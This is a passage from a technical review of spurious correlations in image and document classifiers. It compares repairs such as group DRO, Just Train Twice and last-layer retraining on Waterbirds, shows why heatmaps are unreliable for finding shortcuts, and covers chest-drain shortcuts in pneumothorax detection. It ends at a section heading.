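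Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, and reweighting reached 87.6%. Subsampling discarded 95% of the data, but the network had been pretrained on ImageNet and didn't have to learn what a bird looks like from the remaining 224 photos. Reweighting repeats the same 56 waterbirds so often that a large network can memorise them, as Sagawa and colleagues found in their study of model size. With subsampling, larger networks did better on the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is faster and its results stay stable during long training.

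### Weights that follow the loss

Reweighting by group size treats the smallest group as the hardest, which need not be true. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to how badly the network is doing on each group. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

θ = argmin over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | group g]

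Sagawa and colleagues train the network in small steps:

1. Give every group g the same weight q_g.
2. Pick a group at random and compute the loss on photos from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on those photos, with a step proportional to q_g.

Suppose the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other three groups. With η = 0.1, the weight on waterbirds on land grows from 25% to 69% after each group has been sampled ten times.

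Group DRO does little if the network can fit every training photo, because the training loss is then close to zero in all four groups, including the worst. With ordinary settings, it classified every training photo correctly but only 76.9% of the worst group's test photos. Making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual prevented the perfect fit and raised worst-group test accuracy to 84.6%.

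Even then, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test photos than on training photos, compared with one point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of photos in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%. Average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for standard training.

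The same search gave 88.0% for reweighting. With the right weights, reweighting could in theory match group DRO on simple models, but such weights may not exist for neural networks.

### Training twice

Both balancing and group DRO need to know the background of every training photo. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a first network's mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
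2. Collect the training photos that it gets wrong, called the error set E.
3. Train a new network in which each photo in E counts λ times.

The loss for the last step is

λ × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other photos)

The first network should misclassify mainly the photos whose backgrounds mislead it. On Waterbirds, stopping its training after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked best. Stopping much earlier or later makes its errors less informative about which photos have misleading backgrounds. The final network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%.

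The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The published rates imply that it had about 260 photos in all, and that more than half of them showed waterbirds on water, which the method's rationale would not suggest, because the background in those photos gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network got them wrong because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training photos. Without these photos, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Replacing every photo in the error set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference.

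Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving more weight to waterbirds in general. The results of Idrissi and colleagues support this. When they balanced the two kinds of bird but not the backgrounds, they got 86.1%, slightly more than the 85.6% from Just Train Twice.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave most of the network alone. They replace only the weights that the last layer of a ResNet-50 gives to a photo's 2,048 features, written φ(x) for a photo x. The repair has four steps:

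1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. From photos that the network has not trained on, take a set with equally many from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set.

With y = 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the new weights w and constant b minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · φ(x) + b))) + λ Σ|w_j|

The last term penalises every weight, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer ten times on different balanced sets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

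Part of this advantage may come from extra data. The balanced photos came from the validation set, which has about 1,200 photos and splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so it should contain more than 100 waterbirds on land, about twice as many as the training set. Other methods used these photos only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such photos should also train on them. They also found that new photos work much better for this than reused training photos, perhaps because the network has already memorised the exceptions in the training set.

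### What the network had already learned

New weights on old features can't add information about birds, so the network must have had that information already. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds of the test photos with plain grey:

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, normal test photos | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
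| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All backgrounds grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird recognised 94% of the worst group once the background was gone. It had learned the core feature about as well as the other networks but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a photo is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a waterbird adds 2 and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird", although the bird alone would give the right answer.

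The last row of the table shows that learning the core feature isn't enough. A network trained on birds against grey recognised them best on grey, but misclassified a quarter of the worst group when the backgrounds were restored, because its training hadn't taught it to ignore them.

These networks also had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet, which includes some of the bird photos used to make Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results when they skipped pretraining and used pictures that pair a digit with an object. The exception was pictures that pair digits with cars and trucks, and only when the digit always matched the label. Shah and colleagues had found that networks classified those pictures by the digit alone, but they had not tested what information the networks held about the vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the networks held some information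 about the vehicles even in that case.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a clearer example of failure. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in photos with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. Retraining the whole network on photos with randomised cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. The network had never properly learned to tell the animals apart, so no choice of last-layer weights could fix it.

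### Which repairs hold up

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says that researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones, but several teams have tested the same repairs on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The figures in the first column come from the papers by Sagawa, Liu, Kirichenko and their colleagues.

| Method | Original papers | Idrissi and colleagues | Alavi |
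|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7–74.9% | 85.5% | 74.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 87.6% | – |
| Subsampling | – | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | – | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining has performed best overall. It beat group DRO on five of six datasets in Alavi's tests and ranked first on average among 17 methods in a 2023 benchmark. Just Train Twice has performed worst. It was no better than well-tuned standard training in one comparison and 12 points behind last-layer retraining in the other. Alavi used the same optimiser for every method and always kept the network from the end of training, which puts methods that depend on carefully choosing when to stop training at a disadvantage.

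*SAGE* (2026) still lists Just Train Twice at 86.7%, but its figures for that method match those of Liu and colleagues to the decimal, so they are probably copied and not new evidence. It also lists DISC, a method that uses no group labels at all, at 88.7%.

Another approach is to change the background, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Alavi pasted the training birds onto random backgrounds and got a worst-group accuracy of 94.0%. Waterbirds makes this easy because its creators had the outline of every bird. When Alavi instead had software find the spurious feature and edit the photos, worst-group accuracy was only 80.0%. The edits rarely damaged the bird, but across his datasets, most edits failed to change the type of background.

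Editing mistakes can also make the classifier less accurate. In a version of the dataset with a watermark as a second spurious feature, Alavi randomised only the backgrounds and let 5% of the edits swap in the wrong kind of bird without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Someone has to label the groups

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but it needs them to choose the stopping point and λ. When Liu and colleagues chose these by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues found the same problem with every method they tried, including standard training. Without group labels in the validation set, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

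A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation photos, but only 76.0% with half as many. However, the Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because half of its birds are on the wrong background. Sagawa and colleagues warn that an ordinary validation set would be as skewed as the training data, making this kind of tuning noisier.

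Group DRO can still help when the group labels are imperfect. On the CelebA hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for gender with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training.

Group DRO cannot correct for a group that is missing from the training set. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), its worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set had no mismatched birds. With standard training, the drop is smaller, from 64.9% to 46.4% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025). The grey-background test suggests that last-layer retraining could still work with a small balanced set from another source. *Birds of a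 Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports over 90% without any mismatched birds, using models pretrained on images and text and then trained further to ignore backgrounds.

### What pasted birds leave out

Real photos rarely meet the conditions that hold in Waterbirds, where there are only two types of background, both known in advance, and the bird alone is almost always enough to determine the label.

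*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the same four groups but changed the mix of species among the mismatched birds between training and testing. Most of the methods it tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The paper also reports results on a corrected version of the dataset, because some of the original labels are wrong.

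In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried last-layer retraining on more realistic medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Photos often contain more than one spurious feature. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues reported that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Alavi explains how this can happen with a simple linear model. (He discloses that AI tools helped to draft his proofs and that a model-based review checked them.)

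In the model, each cue has a strength of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. A cue that points to the right answer adds its strength to the total, and one that points to the wrong answer subtracts it. The model is right when the total is above zero.

Suppose that the bird agrees with the label 92% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their strengths are 2.44, 2.94 and 2.20. For photos in which the bird points to the right answer, the totals are:

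| What misleads | Using all three cues | After removing the watermark's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background | 2.44 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 1.70, right | 2.44 − 2.94 = −0.50, wrong |
| Background and watermark | 2.44 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −2.70, wrong | 2.44 − 2.94 = −0.50, wrong |

In the first row, the watermark had offset the misleading background. Without the watermark, the model gets those photos wrong, although it gives the background no more weight than before. The worst group still improves, from −2.70 to −0.50, and Alavi proves that in this model the worst group can never get worse as training removes more shortcuts.

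He found the same pattern in the bird photos with watermarks. When he randomised the watermark in training, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on photos where only the background was misleading, but worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both the watermark and the background raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Repairs based on weighting can have the same side effect. UrbanCars is a set of 8,000 pictures of city and country cars in which the background and a second object each match the type of car 95% of the time (*ExMap*, 2024; *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, 2024). In Alavi's tests, Just Train Twice removed the loss of accuracy from a mismatched background but increased the loss from a mismatched object to 16.4 points. A developer who checked only the background would have missed this increase and thought the repair had worked.

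### Better accuracy, same exposure

Training on a photo can also compromise the privacy of the person in it. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular photo was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the set consists of patients' scans.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, tested whether repairs for spurious correlations also reduce this exposure. Their attack trains 32 networks of its own on Waterbirds, half of them with the photo in question and half without. It then compares the target network's confidence on that photo with the confidence of each half:

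Λ = P(confidence | photo in training set) / P(confidence | photo not in training set)

A high Λ suggests that the target network trained on the photo. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the attack wrongly accused about 3% of photos outside the training set, and counted how many real training photos it identified:

| Training | Matching background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% | 30.9% |
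| Group DRO | 3.1% | 31.1% |
| Last layer retrained | 3.1% | 33.2% |

Random guessing would identify 3%, so the attack revealed almost nothing about the photos with a matching background. It identified nearly a third of the mismatched ones, and neither repair reduced that share. The mismatched group on Waterbirds is tiny, but CelebA showed a similar gap. At a much stricter cut-off, the attack identified 4.6% of the most exposed group there and 0.3% of the least exposed. A dataset of satellite images with 62 classes showed no such gap.

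Zhang and colleagues attribute the exposure to the network memorising individual exceptions. The repairs leave most of this memorisation in place. Retraining the last layer doesn't change the layers below it, and group DRO memorised the exceptions slightly more than standard training did. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one example, gave the worst group some protection on CelebA but reduced accuracy. It made no clear difference on Waterbirds.

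### The four groups for identity documents

For the face and the identity card, the document takes the place of the bird and the face takes the place of the background. The 10,000 invented photos from the worked example fall into these groups:

| | Face visible | No face |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 950 | 50 |
| No document | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Photos that show a document but no face are the scarce group, at one photo in 200. The portrait printed on a card also counts as a face, so in these photos the portrait is either covered or outside the frame.

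The developer should group the photos by whether they show a document and whether they show a face, instead of by whether they are labeled "risky" and whether they show a face. The collection has 170 risky photos without a face, but 120 of them show other things, such as an address on a parcel, so giving that group more weight would mostly train the network on those. Accuracy for the whole group could also be high while the network missed most of the cards without a face, which is the same problem as the changing mix of bird species.

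Balancing the four groups also changes what the scores mean. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the network detects 60% of documents whether or not a face is present. In the balanced data, half of all photos show a document, so a photo with no detected document gets a score of

(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%

The score is the same with and without a face, so the spurious correlation is gone. But at the old threshold of 10%, the software would now flag every photo in the collection. To correct this, the developer has to restore the real frequency of documents, one in ten. That lowers the score to 6.2%, the figure for a model that ignores faces.

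The software then misses 400 documents, as in the worked example where the face is not used as evidence. Whether training can reduce that number depends on why the network misses them. If it already has good features for documents but underuses them, training a new last layer may be enough. If the face kept it from learning those features, the developer has to retrain the whole network on balanced photos.

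A developer is unlikely to get enough photos of documents without a visible face by chance. A random sample of 1,200 photos, the size of the Waterbirds validation set, would contain about six, and a single mistake would change the accuracy for that group by 17 points. Taking such photos on purpose makes more sense, with cards on desks, in hands and at odd angles. If a thumb covers the portrait in all of them, the classifier could learn the thumb as a new shortcut, so some of the harmless photos should show a thumb on a playing card or a bus ticket. The cards should carry invented names and numbers, because a membership inference attack is most likely to identify photos from the smallest group as training data.

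## Copyright tags and document codes as hidden shortcuts

The repairs tested on Waterbirds start from a spurious feature that researchers already know about. In two other datasets, nobody suspected the shortcut until researchers examined the trained classifiers. One classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, and several others sorted business documents partly by reference numbers stamped on the page. In both cases, researchers found the first clue in heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed to a score, and then confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Later experiments suggest that the heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence.

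### From the score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos covering 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of an image. Both were highly accurate on horses.

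To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score f(x) and passes it back through the model, one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its share of the score, R_j, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from the tag and 1 from the horse, it passes back 6 to the tag and 2 to the horse. The process conserves total relevance, so the pixel values add up to f(x). Plotting these values as colours produces the heatmap.

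The network's heatmaps were brightest over the horse and its rider. For some photos, the Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest over a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, which no one had noticed until then.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score considerably but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

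### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which finds groups from a table of how alike each pair is.
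4. Check the eigenvalues, a list of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump between two neighbouring values indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

For horses, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. The heatmaps marked a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two groups, they marked the source tag, with upright photos in one group and wide photos in the other. The tag presumably appeared in two groups because its position differed between the two formats. A shortcut that can appear anywhere in the picture, such as a face, may therefore be harder to find this way.

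A second discovery is better evidence for SpRAy, because the researchers already knew about the tag. They had looked through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing anything wrong. SpRAy found an odd group of aeroplane images whose heatmaps marked the edges of the picture. The network needed square images, so the software had filled in the margins, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output.

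SpRAy has worked less well for labelling groups for repairs such as group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that it performed poorly when features were complex or some groups were very small. Documents without a face would be one of these very small groups.

### Reference numbers on business papers

RVL-CDIP is the standard test for software that sorts documents by type. It has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and emails. The pages come from an archive that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Tobacco3482 is a smaller collection from the same source. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped nearly every page with a code, often a Bates number, to track it.

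Bates numbers are archive codes on business documents and are unrelated to identity cards. A readable passport number is part of what makes a photo risky, but a Bates number does not determine whether a page is a letter or an invoice.

An earlier study applied heatmap methods to document classifiers and found that the codes were often among the most relevant features, but did not investigate further. Larson, Duwal and colleagues (2025) focused on the codes in *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification*. Larson and Leach (2026) extended that work in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of the whole collection.

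Larson and Leach first tested how well the codes alone predict a page's category. They trained a classifier on features such as each code's position, its digits and the categories of the training pages with the nearest numbers. It correctly classified 69.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages, compared with about 6% for random guessing. On Tobacco3482 it scored 56.5%, compared with 17.8% for guessing. The image files are named after the codes, and a classifier that saw only the file names scored 68.8% on RVL-CDIP. The codes may predict category because pages of the same type were filed together and numbered consecutively, but the dataset contains no record of the numbering to confirm this.

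About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages start with a 5. Larson and Leach conclude that this digit nearly identifies the category, but that would also require codes starting with 5 to be rare on other pages, which the figure doesn't show.

### Erasing the codes

The codes could be informative without a classifier using them. To test whether classifiers used them, Larson and Leach trained a detector that found the codes with 97% recall, and painted over them in white. For models that take text as input, they also deleted the codes from the text.

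| Model | Accuracy with codes | Accuracy with codes erased |
|---|---|---|
| Donut (page image) | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| DiT (page image) | 92.8% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 (page image) | 90.9% | 87.7% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| SigLIP (page image, not trained on RVL-CDIP) | 56.2% | 58.1% |

The last row, SigLIP, is a control. It had never trained on these pages, so it could not have learned the codes. It and three similar models did slightly better without them, so erasing the codes had not made the pages harder to classify in general. Folder covers were an exception because they can be almost blank without a code, but the trained image models' drop in performance came from the other categories.

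The codes mattered most on pages with doubtful labels. For 3,553 of the 40,000 test pages, reviewers could not settle on a single correct category. Erasing the codes lowered the image models' accuracy by 11.6 to 18.3 points on those pages and by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. When a page's content doesn't support its label, the code may be the best remaining clue, much as the face stood in for undetected documents in the worked example.

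Larson and Leach conclude that the models use the codes mostly to reproduce unsupported labels. That conclusion seems too strong, because the doubtful pages make up only 9% of the test set and account for roughly a third of the image models' total loss. But bad labels appear to make the models rely more on the codes. When the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the image models, erasing the codes lowered scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

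Removing the codes did not make the classifiers work better on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach tested them on 1,002 such documents, which had no codes. Image models trained on code-free pages scored between 3.4 points lower and 0.2 points higher than models trained on the original pages. Correcting the training labels raised their accuracy by 10 to 16 points, so the label errors were a larger problem than the codes.

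### Searching for the edit that changes the answer

*DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) gave separate evidence about the codes using counterfactual images, which are versions of a page altered so that the classifier puts them in a different category. A generative model makes each image by adding noise to a compressed version of the page and removing it in small steps, steering the result towards the new category while keeping it close to the original.

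This often changes much more than necessary, so a second stage undoes as much as it can. It divides the new page into quarters and restores the original content in each one. If the classifier still gives the new category with nearly the same confidence, the original content stays. If not, the program divides that quarter into smaller squares and tries again, down to squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The remaining changes are a small edit that still changes the classifier's answer.

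In some cases, the only remaining edit was inserting or deleting an identification code. Saifullah and colleagues show examples on RVL-CDIP but don't report how common they were. The method searches for edits that change the classifier's answer, so these examples prove that a code can change the answer, but not that codes usually decide it. Unlike the Ferrari test, the search didn't require anyone to suspect the codes beforehand.

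### Heatmaps from a model without the shortcut

The horse tag made heatmaps look like a good way to discover unknown shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts in photos of dogs and in X-rays of hands and knees. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

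They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. To calculate a model's spurious score, they took pictures that the model did not assign to that class, added the planted feature and measured the percentage that switched to it. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 85%, and as normal if its score was below 10% for every planted feature.

The researchers compared heatmaps from both kinds of model for the same tagged pictures. The table shows how closely the heatmaps for the dog photos resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical.

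| Heatmap method | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly for a model that ignored it as for one that relied on it, and with input gradients they marked it more strongly for the model that ignored it. The two kinds of model were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays, but even there the normal model's heatmaps partly matched the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a heatmap to mark.

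Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw an explanation. Neither group rejected the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, so it can reveal reliance on tags only if someone thinks to test for them.

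### Conspicuous or informative

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning behind the horse-tag discovery more directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos and tested each network on all three. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random dog above a random cat.

| Watermark in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on no watermarks |
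|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92% | 79% | 86% |
| On half of each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| On none | 85% | 87% | 90% |

The first network had learned the watermark as a shortcut, since it did much worse when the watermark no longer went with dogs. The other two had no such shortcut to learn, yet five heatmap methods, including LRP with the settings from 2019, highlighted the watermark for all three. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%.

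The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous parts of a picture. But they discarded the sign of each pixel's relevance, which can show whether the pixel counted for or against a label, so a signed heatmap might distinguish the networks better.

A heatmap can also mark a feature that is uninformative by itself but helps the network interpret other features. If a translucent watermark covers part of a cat, the network may need to detect the watermark to correct for its effect on how the fur looks.

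The finding about the horse tag holds despite this criticism, because it is based on the edited pictures. The contrast between the two classifiers also supports it, since only one of them produced heatmaps centred on the tag.

### Can explanations find what nobody suspects?

The replies to Adebayo and colleagues offer some hope. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown spurious correlations, and argues that some may be effective. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction back to regions of the training pictures. As the researchers planted a patch in a growing share of those pictures, the method increasingly singled it out. But they applied the method to test pictures that also contained the patch, so they knew where to look.

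*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closer to an answer, though for sound recordings. Its method looks for concepts that recur across many explanations, much as SpRAy looks for recurring heatmaps. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method described three of these clearly and the fourth only vaguely, as a continuous sound instead of wind. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. Four cases are too few to show how well the method would find unplanted shortcuts.

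### What a heatmap on a face can prove

Suppose that a photo shows a face and an identity card, and the heatmap is brightest over the face. LRP divides up the score that the model gave and does not calculate what the score would have been without the face. The two can differ completely. Take a unit that receives 2 from the face and 1 from the card, but whose output cannot exceed 1:

score = min(1, 2 + 1) = 1

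LRP gives two-thirds of this score to the face and one-third to the card. The heatmap correctly shows that the face contributed more to the total, but removing only the face leaves the score at min(1, 1) = 1. Removing only the card also leaves it at min(1, 2) = 1, so the score falls only if both are removed.

To show that the face changed the score, someone has to remove only the face from the photo and run the classifier again, as in the test proposed earlier for privacy classifiers. They should also do the reverse, as in the Ferrari test, and add a face to photos that have none. The test should record the change in the score as well as the number of changed decisions. In the worked example, adding a face to the photos with neither a face nor a detected document would give a spurious score of 100% at a threshold of 10% and zero at a threshold of 50%. Adding an equally conspicuous object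 instead, such as a dinner plate, would show whether the model responds to faces in particular.

Even a clear result doesn't prove that the face is spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate heatmap marks genuine and spurious features in the same way. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as which changes to the picture would change the true answer, or where the correlation fails. For the business papers, that meant knowing that the codes were stamped on during the lawsuits, after the documents had been written.

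## Medical risk read from drains, rulers and past treatment

A tube, a ruler or an ink mark often appears in a medical image only after a doctor has found or suspected a disease. A classifier that relies on these objects therefore works best on patients whose illness someone has already noticed.

### The tube beside a collapsed lung

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or completely collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is usually easy to see on an X-ray, but the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be a faint line.

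Many chest X-ray classifiers learn from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) clinical centre. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and some X-rays taken after treatment are still labelled "pneumothorax".

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then recorded which test X-rays showed a drain, and found one in 80% of those with a pneumothorax.

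The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random X-ray with the disease scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Pneumothorax X-rays | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | – |

The AUC figures aren't quite consistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is small compared with the gap between the two groups' AUCs.

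### Why the classifier misses untreated patients

A causal graph, in which each arrow means "causes", shows what a drain can and can't tell a classifier:

- collapsed lung → signs of collapse on the X-ray
- collapsed lung → diagnosis → drain → tube on the X-ray
- drain → less danger to the patient

An X-ray may show no drain because the lung is healthy or because nobody has yet diagnosed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A model that relies on the drain treats its absence as evidence against pneumothorax in both cases, even though the software is meant to find undiagnosed patients.

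Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. If a model relies on the drain, ranking patients by its score could therefore put the safer ones first. The drain reduces the danger, whereas the face in the identity card example had no effect on it.

In the worked example, the software caught fewer documents once people covered the portraits. A model that relies on drains would likewise find fewer pneumothoraces in an emergency department, where hardly any new patients have a drain. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warned that a model could clear patients in this situation because they have no drain.

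The comparison by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doesn't prove that the drain itself caused the gap. Small collapses are harder to see, and doctors may leave them to heal without a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence from CheXpert, another chest X-ray dataset. Networks trained on it detect pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other, and drains are also more common in one sex. When the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the difference, although a non-significant difference can still be real. Editing the drain out of an X-ray and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

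### Finding a group that nobody recorded

Hospital records list a patient's age and sex, so developers can easily check accuracy for those groups. ChestX-ray14 has no label for drains, so checking accuracy for patients with and without them is harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, in which one label covers several distinct groups and the average hides poor performance on some of them.

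The researchers tested whether a program could have found the drain group without a radiologist. The program applied k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of similar groups, to the network's internal features for the pneumothorax X-rays. In the cluster where the network made many errors, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster where it made few. A person looking at the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other showed metal hardware.

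*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training tends to make a network ignore variations that don't matter for its task. The feature that separates two groups may therefore be missing from the numbers that the program clusters.

The labels in ChestX-ray14 still complicate new research. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) urges caution about the share of cases a model finds there because the dataset includes treated patients. It repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax. The outlines confirm that the disease is visible, but drains can still appear in the images.

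### Rulers and ink around a mole

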